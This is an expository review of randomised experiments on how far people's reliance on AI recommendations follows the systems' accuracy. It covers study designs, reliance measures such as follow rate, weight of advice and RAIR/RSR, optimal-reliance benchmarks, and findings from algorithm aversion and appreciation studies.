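# How people's reliance on AI recommendations follows accuracy: the evidence from randomised experiments

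## What the experiments test and how they are built

Reliance on an AI recommendation means letting it determine or shift one's own decision. This differs from stated trust, because people may ignore a system they praise or follow one they distrust. Psychologists and computer scientists study reliance in randomised experiments. Participants see a recommendation while deciding cases, and the researchers vary how good the system is, what participants hear about it, or whether they learn the right answer afterwards. The experiments test whether people follow accurate systems more than inaccurate ones, and by how much.

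A single trial can be very short. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore showed 202 people a photograph and asked them to guess the weight of the person in it. Participants made a guess and gave a confidence rating. They all then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and made a final guess. An accurate final guess earned entry into a raffle for $10. Some participants read that an algorithm had computed the advice from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged the estimates. The advice was one pound off the real weight.

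### Own answer first, or recommendation at once

In the weight-guessing trial, people give their own answer before they see the advice. Most of the field uses this order, including 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Four of the 22 showed the recommendation together with the case, and some of those four used both orders.

If researchers record a person's first answer to a case before showing the AI's recommendation, they can see whether the person then changed it. Otherwise they can see only whether the final decision matches the recommendation, which can happen by coincidence. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, use "yielding" only for decisions that match the recommendation when the person sees it and would not have matched it otherwise. The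 follow rate is meant to measure the same thing. It is the share of cases in which a person adopts the recommendation, counted where possible only among cases where the person's first answer differed from it.

Counting only disagreements leaves fewer trials to analyse. One analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had 206 usable trials from 27 people. Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour under study. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people stick to an intuitive judgment even while they admit that another is more likely to be right. People may likewise defend an answer they have just typed, so asking for one first could understate how readily they follow a system that shows its recommendation straight away.

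When participants see the recommendation at once, researchers need a control group that decides alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which draws on datasets from earlier studies, describes the calculation. If 40% of the control group disagree with the recommendation on a case, but only 10% of the people who saw it do, disagreement has fallen by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the acceptance rate for that case is 75%. This is a net figure for the group, in which anyone the recommendation pushed into disagreeing cancels out someone it persuaded, so researchers cannot tell from it which individuals changed their minds.

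### What researchers randomise

The most direct approach is to vary accuracy itself. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 undergraduates discuss five two-option questions about science, logic and probability with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time (42 people), half the time (44) or never (37). The researchers then measured whether people followed the model in the fifth. Because participants were randomly assigned to these groups, a reliable difference on the fifth question comes from the model's record in the first four. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used a similar design, with eight decisions per person. The researchers varied whether the system sometimes withheld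 its advice during the first six decisions, and measured acceptance on the last two.

Researchers can also vary what people are told about a system's accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes stated accuracy, the figure participants read, from observed accuracy, which they experience as they use the system. Comparing stated figures alone can show how much the figure affects people's reliance, but not whether it still does after they have seen the system make mistakes.

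Outcome feedback, which means showing people the correct answer after a decision, is a third candidate. Jones and colleagues gave it in their first experiment and withheld it in their second, which was otherwise identical. Comparing two separately recruited samples is weaker than randomly assigning feedback within one experiment, which they did in their third, crossing feedback with the model's accuracy. The effect of feedback is still hard to interpret, because people can learn from correct answers about their own performance as well as the system's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) (DGP stands for "data-generating process"), an experiment without feedback, suggests that future studies could separate the two by showing people the truth, the AI's accuracy, or both their own performance and the AI's.

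*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) already used a version of that separation. Some participants saw how a statistical model's forecasts had turned out, some saw how their own had, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

Payment differs widely between experiments, but few experiments vary it among their own participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers that used crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and 52 of those papers mentioned bonuses. Only a few deliberately varied the pay, and their results were mixed. One found that rewards affected overreliance, and another found that the amount at stake had no effect on trust. The rule for earning a bonus can matter as much as its size. In their second study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 206 people to three bonus rules (70, 69 and 67 people). Those who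 earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than those under either of the two stricter rules, though one of these differences was borderline (p = .059). The generous rule made people more confident in their own forecasts but did not change their confidence in the model.

Finally, the photograph experiment kept the advice the same and changed only the label saying where it came from. This isolates what people believe about algorithms in general, but it cannot show whether they respond to accuracy, because the accuracy never changed.

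### Two questions that look like one

The experiments test whether people rely more on AI systems that are more accurate, and whether they can tell a given system's right answers from its wrong ones. A person may do one but not the other, and the usual summary figures combine the two.

Suppose two systems are right in 90% and 60% of the cases where the person disagrees with them. Anna follows the better system in 80% of those cases and the poorer one in 50%, whether or not the recommendation is right. Her reliance slope, the change in follow rate for each percentage point of difference in accuracy, is 1 point (30 divided by 30). Her discrimination gap, the follow rate for right recommendations minus the follow rate for wrong ones, is zero. Ben ignores which system he is using and judges each recommendation on its merits. He follows 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of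 30 points. Overall, he follows the better system in 67% of cases and the poorer one in 58%. His slope is therefore also positive, at 0.3, because the better system makes more right recommendations, even though he has formed no opinion of either system.

A higher follow rate for the better system therefore doesn't prove that people have noticed its quality. A cleaner test compares how often people follow each system when it is right and, separately, how often they follow each when it is wrong. The fifth conversation in Jones and colleagues allows this comparison because the model argued for the true answer with some people and the false one with others, regardless of its record.

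Much of the literature does not make this separation. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 papers they reviewed measure reliance from final decisions alone. By that measure, a person who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate system looks well calibrated, even if they read none of them.

### What a large sample buys

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 that compared people with and without algorithmic help. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. In trials with more people, each person tended to make fewer decisions. These figures describe the field only roughly, because the review relied on an AI search tool with one human checker, and 206 of the 274 trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases.

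The size of the difference an experiment can reliably detect depends on the number of people per condition. With two groups of 40, one decision each and follow rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40), or about 11 percentage points. Such an experiment has the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is around 31 points. With 250 people per group, the threshold falls to about 12.5 points. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues had about 40 people per group. When it compared how often the model persuaded people in the fifth conversation, the always-right and half-right versions differed at p = .086, and the half-right and always-wrong versions at p = .081. Those differences may well be real, but 80-odd people are too few to tell. Looking only at false claims left groups of 24 and 21 people.

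Dietvorst and colleagues ran the same study at two sample sizes, which shows directly how sample size affects the clarity of a result. They tested whether people who had watched a model outperform them would still choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. The result was unclear with 410 participants, about 100 per condition (p = .111). When they repeated the study with 1,036 participants, about 250 per condition, they found fairly firm evidence that people did choose it less often (p = .002). The strength of the association was similar in both studies, at 0.09 in the smaller and 0.11 in the larger on a scale from 0 to 1, as calculated from the published test statistics.

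Collecting more decisions per person is a poor substitute for recruiting more people, because one person's decisions resemble each other. If any two of them correlate at ρ, then m decisions carry as much information about a group's average follow rate as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, 28 decisions are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones, and the equivalent number never exceeds 5 no matter how long the session is. Long sessions can show change over time, which a single decision cannot, but Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 trials (18.6%) examined how the effect of assistance shifted with exposure or whether it lingered after the assistance ended.

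It also matters whether researchers randomise people or individual decisions. In 189 of those trials each person had a fixed assignment, while in 52 the researchers randomised every decision, so each person saw a mix of assisted and unassisted cases. The second method needs fewer people (a median of 27.5, against 100.5), but its weakness is carry-over. If people rely on a system more the longer they use it, someone who sees it on half the cases never builds up the habit that constant use would produce, and the estimate for constant use will be wrong.

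The number of distinct cases also limits what an experiment can show. The photograph experiment had 202 participants, one photograph and one piece of advice. It provides a good deal of evidence about how people respond to that photograph, but another 2,000 participants would not have shown whether the result holds for other tasks. Logg and colleagues addressed this by repeating the comparison with forecasts of song rankings (215 people) and romantic attraction (286). A larger sample also doesn't change what kind of people take part. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, the average study had 309 participants, but 20 of the 22 papers used novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

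Experiments also differ in how many accuracy levels they test. Two levels can show a difference in reliance, but at least three are needed to distinguish a steady rise from a threshold below which people stop listening. The spacing of the levels also matters. On a two-option question, an adviser who is right half the time provides no useful information, whereas one who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided that people notice and do the opposite. The step from 0% to 50% in Jones and colleagues therefore measures something different from the step from 50% to 100%.

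### Where the designs come from

The format in which people answer, receive advice and then revise their answer comes from research on human advice. Logg and colleagues credit it to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). Psychologists call it the judge-adviser system, in which the "judge" decides and the adviser only advises. The most robust finding from this research is that people underuse advice. On average they move 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although moving halfway would generally make them more accurate. Jones and colleagues, however, list several studies in which judges relied more on advisers with a better record. In some cases judges responded to quality without any feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were far worse than their own. The advisers were nearly always human, and the advice was usually a number or a choice between two options.

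Much of the vocabulary for relying on AI too much or too little comes from research on automation. The terms "misuse" and "disuse" gave way to "overreliance" and "underreliance", while "complacency" and "automation bias" are still used for the habit of following a machine without checking it. Early experiments with computer advice had mixed results. As Logg and colleagues recount, Dijkstra and colleagues found in 1998 that people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it supposedly came from an expert system than when the same argument came from a human. Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2002 that people who had seen an algorithm err turned to human judgment.

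Dietvorst and colleagues named the second pattern algorithm aversion. In their first study, 361 people forecast how well business-school applicants would do. Three groups of 90 spent 15 practice rounds seeing the results of a statistical model, of their own forecasts, or of both, while a control group of 91 skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for all ten paid rounds. The model was more accurate, with a correlation of .53 between forecast and outcome, compared with .16 for the participants. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform their own forecasts. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own larger errors did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves.

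Four years later Logg and colleagues reported the opposite and called it algorithm appreciation. In the photograph task, people moved 45% of the way towards the advice when it came from "an algorithm" and 30% when it came from other people. When asked to predict the result of one of the later experiments, researchers in the field expected aversion.

The two findings conflict less than their names imply. In the control groups of the 2015 studies, where nobody had seen the model err, people chose it more often than they chose the human. Participants in 2015 also usually had to give up their own forecasts entirely to use the model's, while those in 2019 could move their estimates partway towards the advice, and the algorithm's advice was compared with advice from other people. When Logg and colleagues made 403 people choose between an algorithm and either themselves or someone else, the preference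 for the algorithm was weaker among those choosing between it and themselves. Even when people showed appreciation, they gave the algorithm's estimate less than half the weight, although it was almost exactly right, which they had no way of knowing. Neither team randomised how accurate the system was. Dietvorst's team varied whether people saw its errors, and Logg's team mainly varied how the source was labelled.

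## How reliance is measured and how much would be right

Researchers can measure reliance by the choices that Dietvorst's team counted or the shifts that Logg's team measured. They also count how often people's answers match the AI's, how often people change their answers and how often they accept the AI's mistakes. These measures can give different results for the same behaviour, and some show reliance where there is none. Researchers need a benchmark to judge whether people rely too much or too little. The right benchmark depends on how accurate people are on their own and on whether they can tell good recommendations from bad.

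### Why matching answers mislead

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis found it in eight of the 22 papers they reviewed. Its weakness is that it also counts answers that match by coincidence.

People who ignore a system's recommendations can still agree with it more often when it is more accurate. Suppose Clara answers questions with two options without looking at the recommendations, gets 60% right, and makes errors that are independent of the system's. She and the system agree when both are right or both are wrong. With a system of accuracy a, that happens in 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) of cases, which is 50% for a system that is right half the time and 56% for one that is right 80% of the time. A researcher who measured reliance by agreement would find a slope of 0.2 (6 points of agreement for 30 points of accuracy),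 although Clara relied on neither system. This false slope is always 2h − 1, where h is the person's accuracy alone, so it grows with skill. Someone who is right 90% of the time would show a slope of 0.8.

The same coincidence produces a false discrimination gap. Clara matches 60% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. The gap arises because she has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which she used to answer the questions but never to evaluate the advice.

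Raw agreement can also understate a real response. If Clara starts reading the recommendations and switches in 60% of her disagreements with the poorer system and 70% of those with the better one, her reliance slope is 0.33. Her raw agreement rises only from 80% to 87%, a slope of 0.23, because the better system disagrees with her less often and so gives her fewer chances to switch.

### Counting changes of mind

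The follow rate avoids these problems because it counts only cases where the person and the system initially disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level in the same way. When Clara ignores the system, her follow rate is zero, however accurate the system is.

How strongly reliance appears to follow accuracy depends on which decisions are counted. Eight of the papers in the review by Raees and Papangelis report a "switch fraction", the share of all decisions that people change after seeing the advice. When Clara reads the recommendations, she changes 30% of her decisions with the poorer system and 31% with the better one. Her response to accuracy almost disappears on this measure because she gives way in a larger share of her disagreements with the better system but disagrees with it less often.

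The follow rate also has faults. A system's mistakes are more likely than its correct answers to provoke disagreement, so it is right less often in disagreements than it is overall. Clara disagrees with the 80%-accurate system on 44% of questions. Only the system is right on 32% of all questions and only she is right on 12%, so the system is right in 73% of their disagreements. The system that is right half the time is right in only 40% of its disagreements with her.

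The measure also depends on a first answer that the system has not influenced, and there may not be one in a long session. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people to judge whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Every participant used two versions of an AI tool, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many dengue cases. They observed that repeated use could shift the diagnoses people gave before they saw the advice. If people come to think like the system, they disagree with it less, and the follow rate does not capture this influence.

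For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. If the two are close, a small change can produce an extreme weight. For example, moving from 162 to 165 when the advice is 163 gives a weight of 3. Researchers have to drop or cap such cases, and the choice can change the average. The average also doesn't show how individuals behave. A mean weight of 0.45 could come from everyone moving 45% of the way to the advice, or from 45% of people adopting it and the rest ignoring it.

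None of these measures takes account of whether the recommendation was right.

### Separating right recommendations from wrong ones

Researchers most commonly account for correctness by counting errors case by case. Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and underreliance is the share of right ones that they reject. Thirteen of the 22 papers report overreliance and eight report underreliance. When researchers calculate these shares from final decisions alone, the results have the same fault as raw agreement. If Clara again ignores the system, she still gives the same wrong answer on 40% of its mistakes and a different answer on 40% of its correct recommendations, so she scores 40% for both overreliance and underreliance.

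Schemmer and colleagues proposed a newer pair of measures in 2023, which use only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. When the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice. When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person keeps their answer. Both would ideally equal 1. Ten of the 22 papers had adopted at least one of these measures by 2025.

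The table gives each measure's value for Clara when she ignores a system that is right 80% of the time.

| Measure | Formula | Clara's score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | final decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions | 56% |
| Switch fraction | changed decisions ÷ all decisions | 0% |
| Follow rate | switches to the recommendation ÷ disagreements | 0% |
| Overreliance, from final decisions | wrong recommendations matched ÷ wrong recommendations | 40% |
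| Underreliance, from final decisions | right recommendations not matched ÷ right recommendations | 40% |
| RAIR | switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the advice was right | 0% |
| RSR | own right answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right | 100% |

In a two-option task, the discrimination gap on disagreements is RAIR + RSR − 1. Clara's is zero, as expected. Ben, from the earlier example, has a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.6, which gives his gap of 30 points.

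The weakness of RAIR and RSR is that they use so few cases. Over 20 questions with the 80%-accurate system, Clara can expect about six cases that count towards RAIR and two or three that count towards RSR. With a system that is right 95% of the time, she can expect less than one case that counts towards RSR. Some participants will have no RSR at all, and the rest will have scores based on different questions, because each person's own errors determine which cases count. When questions have more than two options, a person and a system can also give different wrong answers, and neither measure covers those disagreements.

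Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Raees and Papangelis list three labels in the literature for switching from a wrong answer to a right one on an AI's advice: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

### How much reliance would be best

Let h be a person's accuracy alone, a the system's accuracy and r the follow rate. Assume for now that the person follows right and wrong recommendations equally often, and keeps any answer that the system shares. If their errors are independent, a final answer can be right in three ways. Both were right from the start (ah of cases), only the system was right and the person followed it, or only the person was right and stuck to their answer:

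final accuracy = ah + r·a(1 − h) + (1 − r)·h(1 − a)

This simplifies to h + r(a − h). Accuracy equals the person's own at a follow rate of zero and the system's at 100%, and it changes linearly in between. The formula holds even when their errors overlap, because the share of cases that only the system gets right minus the share that only the person gets right is always a − h.

Clara, again with h = 0.6, follows the 80%-accurate system in 70% of disagreements and reaches 74% accuracy, when she could have reached 80% by always following it. She follows the 50%-accurate system in 60% of disagreements and reaches 54%, when she could have reached 60% by ignoring it. She loses six percentage points to underreliance in the first case and six to overreliance in the second, and both losses come from the same shallow slope of 0.33. Her residual reliance is 60%, the rate at which she follows a system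 that is no better than a coin toss.

When people cannot tell good advice from bad, their expected accuracy changes in a straight line with how often they follow the system. They therefore do best by following it every time if its accuracy (a) exceeds their own (h), and never if h exceeds a. The ideal follow rate jumps from 0 to 100% as a passes h.

If Clara instead followed each system as often as it is right, for example an 80%-accurate system 80% of the time, she would score 76% with the better system and 55% with the poorer one. These scores are four and five points below what the step would give her, even though her slope would be exactly 1 and her behaviour would look perfectly calibrated. When she and the better system disagree, it has a 73% chance of being right and she has a 27% chance, so siding with herself lowers her expected score unless she knows something about the particular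 question.

To judge a slope, researchers therefore need to know how accurate people are without help and where each system falls relative to that. Between systems that are 50% and 80% accurate, Clara's ideal follow rate rises from 0 to 100%, a slope of 3.3. Between systems that are 70% and 90% accurate, her ideal slope is zero, because both are better than she is and she should always follow either. If people in an experiment follow two good systems equally often, they are not necessarily making a mistake.

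Because people differ in skill, a group's average follow rate can rise gradually with a system's accuracy even if each member always follows the system when it is more accurate than they are and never follows it when it is less accurate. If participants' own accuracies were spread evenly between 50% and 90%, a quarter of them would, under this rule, always follow a system that is right 60% of the time, and three quarters would always follow one that is right 80% of the time. A smooth curve for a group therefore does not show that individuals are matching their follow rate to accuracy.

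People can combine their own numerical estimate with an adviser's, which they cannot do with yes-or-no answers. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight of advice that minimises the expected squared error is v/(v + u), where v is the variance of the person's errors and u is the variance of the adviser's. This weight is 0.5 when the two estimates are equally good and 0.8 when the adviser's error variance is a quarter of the person's. Reliance should therefore rise smoothly with the adviser's quality, so the step rule for yes-or-no decisions is the wrong standard for experiments in which people guess how much something weighs or forecast sales.

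The step also assumes that people know how accurate they and the system are, and that they consider all errors equally bad. A participant who has seen five recommendations can't be confident about either accuracy. And if missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, it can be sensible to override an "all clear" from a more accurate system.

### When people can tell good advice from bad

Clara's follow rate may also depend on whether the recommendation is right. If she follows the 80%-accurate system in 90% of the disagreements where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, her final accuracy is 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.84. This is higher than both her own 60% and the system's 80%, a result called complementarity. She follows the system in 76% of disagreements. If she had followed it in the same number of disagreements picked at random, her accuracy would have been 75%, so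 her ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones adds almost nine percentage points.

The same ability to spot errors can make results worse than the system's own when the system is more accurate. If the system is right 95% of the time and Clara's two follow rates stay at 90% and 40%, she scores 93%, two points below the system alone. Only 32% of the recommendations she overrides are then wrong, compared with 69% for the 80%-accurate system, because the more accurate system makes fewer mistakes. People who are moderately good at spotting errors should override a very accurate system less often, and only on stronger evidence.

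Complementarity therefore depends on the system's accuracy as well as the size of the discrimination gap. To achieve it, people must correct more mistakes than they introduce by overriding correct recommendations, and a highly accurate system makes few mistakes to correct.

### The case against counting errors one by one

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the AI more. Yet researchers who count errors case by case often find that people lose the most accuracy by accepting wrong recommendations, and call this overreliance.

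Both can be true, as Clara's case shows. If she follows the 80%-accurate system in 90% of disagreements, whether or not it is right, she is right 78% of the time. She takes bad advice in 10.8% of all cases and rejects good advice in only 3.2%. By that count she relies too much on the system, but following it less often, still without telling good advice from bad, would lower her accuracy. She accepts more bad recommendations than she rejects good ones because she accepts most recommendations of both kinds.

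A second objection is that the count depends on how each decision turned out. Someone who follows advice with a 90% chance of being right has made a good decision even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The count gives this case the same weight as one where the advice was obviously worse than the person's own answer, or one where the two were about equally likely to be right. It also doesn't separate judging how likely the system is to be right from deciding what to do given that judgment. A person who misjudges the system may need information about its accuracy, but one who judges it correctly and still chooses badly may need something else, or may value the outcomes differently from how the researcher assumed.

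Guo and colleagues replace the count with comparisons to an ideal decision-maker, who must choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Their *rational baseline* is the accuracy, or payoff, of always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. Their *rational benchmark* is what the ideal decision-maker could achieve using all the information available in each case. The difference between the two is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

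They then divide the gap between the participant's actual performance and the benchmark into two parts. They imagine a decision-maker who follows the AI exactly as often as the participant did, but picks the best cases in which to do so. The *reliance loss* is how far this decision-maker falls short of the benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss* is how far the participant falls short of this decision-maker, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

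To see the split at work, suppose the 80%-accurate system gives reasons, and that in disagreements with Clara these look sound for 90% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. If there are no other clues, the best policy is to follow whenever the reasons look sound. That gives an accuracy of 84% and a follow rate of 76%, which Guo and colleagues would call the appropriate reliance level. The baseline is 80%. Clara ignores the reasons and follows 70% of the time at random, for an accuracy of 74%. An ideal decision-maker held to the same 70% would reach 82%. So two of her ten lost points are reliance loss and eight are discrimination loss. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the difference between benchmark and baseline, here four points, to put them on a common scale.)

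But their appropriate level of reliance suits only someone who can read the clues. If Clara raised her follow rate to that level, 76%, and still chose at random which recommendations to follow, she would be correct 75% of the time. If she followed every recommendation, which counts as overreliance by this standard, she would be correct 80% of the time. The best follow rate depends on how well a person can tell good recommendations from bad ones, so a benchmark that assumes perfect use of the evidence can lead a less able person away from the rate that is best for them.

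Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had participants answer questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants did better with the AI than either did alone, but explanations brought no further benefit, and Bansal's team suspected overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. However, this reduced their performance very little, and nearly all the loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases. The formula above helps to explain why adjusting the overall follow rate would have made little difference. A uniform change in that rate alters accuracy in proportion to a − h, which Bansal's team had deliberately made small.

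The second experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting them, so the experiment was very unlikely to find complementarity. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted words, and a similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues presume that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was the better judge, which is puzzling because one overall figure cannot show which recommendations are wrong. The third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), asked people to predict re-arrest. Those who answered before seeing the recommendation had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it immediately.

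The size of these discrimination losses is uncertain. To calculate the benchmark, researchers must estimate how likely each side is to be right given everything the participant could see. When nearly every case is unique, as with hotel reviews, they have no repeated cases to estimate this from. Guo and colleagues get an upper bound by treating frequencies in the observed data as the true probabilities, which can amount to letting the ideal decision-maker know the answer. They get a lower bound by grouping similar cases. Their main results use the upper bound, which counts some bad luck as poor discrimination, but they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. The method also applies only when people choose between two answers, not when they give numerical estimates that fall between them.

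The case-by-case measures cannot show whether people should have followed the system more or less often overall, but they are still useful for other purposes. RAIR and RSR together show whether people respond differently to right and wrong advice, without requiring a model of an ideal decision-maker. The share of wrong recommendations that change a right answer shows how much damage a system's mistakes do, which matters if those mistakes have serious consequences. When researchers plant an error that participants know enough to catch, accepting it is a lapse on any definition.

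### From reliance to decision quality

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) work out what researchers can learn from final decisions in two-option tasks when no first answer was recorded. They use "adherence", another name for raw agreement, which is the share of all recommendations that match the final decision.

If a system's accuracy is a and people's adherence (the share of its recommendations they accept) is A, their final accuracy must lie between |a + A − 1| and 1 − |a − A|. When both are 70%, final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%. It is 100% if people accept every right recommendation and reject every wrong one, and 40% if all the recommendations they reject are right. If they choose at random which ones to reject, they can expect 58%, made up of 49% from right recommendations they accept and 9% from wrong ones they reject. Jakubik,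 Schöffer and colleagues (2022) had already described such a range in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a pilot in which 121 people in three groups each judged 12 loan applications. People tended to follow the AI more when it showed the predicted profit or loss from each choice, especially when its recommendation was wrong.

The range also implies a minimum level of reliance for complementarity. To outperform a 70%-accurate system, people must accept more than 40% of its recommendations. For a 90%-accurate system, they must accept more than 80%. In general, if the system's accuracy is a, the share they accept must exceed 2a − 1.

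People can reach the same accuracy by relying on AI in very different ways, so accuracy alone can't show which explanation of the AI's recommendations works better. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations that both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% when the system is 70% accurate. The first makes people more selective, so that they accept only 30% of recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, people accept 90% of recommendations, and the 10% they reject are all correct.

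To capture the difference, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a quality score, Q, which runs from 0 at the bottom of the possible range to 1 at the top. Q is not quite independent of the system's accuracy, and so not quite comparable across studies, although they present it as both. Someone who overrides at random scores 0.3 when accuracy and adherence are both 70%, but 0.1 when both are 90%. A low Q may therefore reflect an accurate system as much as a careless person, so researchers should compare it with the score that random overriding would produce.

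Schoeffer and colleagues also call adherence above the system's accuracy overreliance and adherence below it underreliance, because people can be right every time only when the two are equal. This target can mislead unless people can perfectly tell right recommendations from wrong ones. In one experiment they reanalysed, people with static explanations accepted 86% of the recommendations of a system that was right about 67% of the time. They overrode the other 14%, but most of those recommendations were right (10% of the total, against 4% that were wrong). As a result, their final decisions were right 61.5% of the time. The rule classes them as overreliant, yet they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Guo and colleagues described the same contradiction, and it arises here even though the rule is applied to overall behaviour and not to single cases.

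When people make only a few decisions, they can also appear to improve on a system by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a system is right in seven of ten decisions, someone who accepts seven of its recommendations at random has an 18% chance of beating it. If the system is right in six of ten and the person accepts nine recommendations at random, the chance is 40%. Longer sessions do not always solve this. Over 100 decisions with a 60%-accurate system, a person who accepts 95 recommendations at random still has about a 31% chance of beating it.

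## How much more people rely on more accurate systems

People follow more accurate systems more often, but the increase is usually small. The best evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who ran three experiments with 3,793 people in total. Their results imply that when a system is ten percentage points more accurate, the share of disagreements in which people follow it rises by roughly three to six percentage points. Most later experiments have been smaller or measured something other than this share, and one found that reliance tracked accuracy quite closely.

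### What an accuracy figure does on its own

Yin's team recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to predict whether a speed dater would want to see their date again. The profiles came from real speed-dating events and included the dater's ratings of the other person. For each of 40 dates, participants made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and could then change their own.

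The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read that the model had been right about 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the daters in a large data set, and others read no figure. At each level, some people earned a flat $1.50, while others also earned 10 cents for every correct final prediction, which made ten conditions of about 200 people. Everyone saw the same model predictions for the same 40 dates. To do this without deception, the researchers built four models that had the stated accuracies but made identical predictions for those dates. Any systematic difference between the accuracy groups therefore comes from the figure they read.

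The main measure was the follow rate. Yin and colleagues call it the switch fraction, but other papers use that name for a different measure.

During the first 20 dates, before anyone had learned how well the model was doing, people who were told it was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who were told 60%, 70% or nothing. Of the 39 statistically significant differences between pairs of conditions, 37 were between these two groups and two were within a group. The bonus for correct predictions had no detectable effect (p = .11).

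The paper plots the follow rates but doesn't give the numbers, though the slope can be estimated roughly from its statistics. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in follow rates between people. If individual follow rates had a standard deviation of 33 points, the two clusters would be about 17 points apart. That standard deviation is plausible for people who differ a good deal and who each disagreed with the model on only a handful of dates. The figures they read were on average 27.5 points apart (92.5% against 65%), so the slope would be about 0.6. With a standard deviation of 50 points, the maximum possible for a percentage, it would be about 0.9.

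Participants' reliance rose most between stated accuracies of 70% and 90%, but their own scores show that most of the increase should have come between 60% and 70%, where they barely reacted. Among those told the model was 60% accurate, 146 of about 400 scored above 60% but below 80% on the first 20 dates, and across the whole experiment 3.4% of people scored 80% or more. So roughly 40% of participants could outscore a model that was 60% accurate, about 11% could outscore one that was 70% accurate, and hardly anyone could outscore one that was 90% accurate. If everyone had known their own accuracy and followed any better model every time, the average follow rate would have been about 60% at a stated accuracy of 60%, 89% at 70%, and close to 100% at the two highest accuracies.

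Twenty dates give only a rough measure of a person's skill, and participants had not yet seen their scores. Still, a jump in reliance between 70% and 90% accuracy would make sense if participants believed they were right about 80% of the time. If so, they compared the model with themselves sensibly but overestimated their own accuracy.

### After people see the score

Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's. Because the researchers had chosen the dates so that the model scored 80% for everyone, nearly 97% of participants learned that the model had scored higher than they had.

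Participants' average follow rate then rose in all ten conditions, and the rise was statistically significant in seven. It rose even among people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and had just seen it do worse. But no condition's average went above 60%, the top of the plotted scale. Under the step rule, nearly all participants should have followed the model every time.

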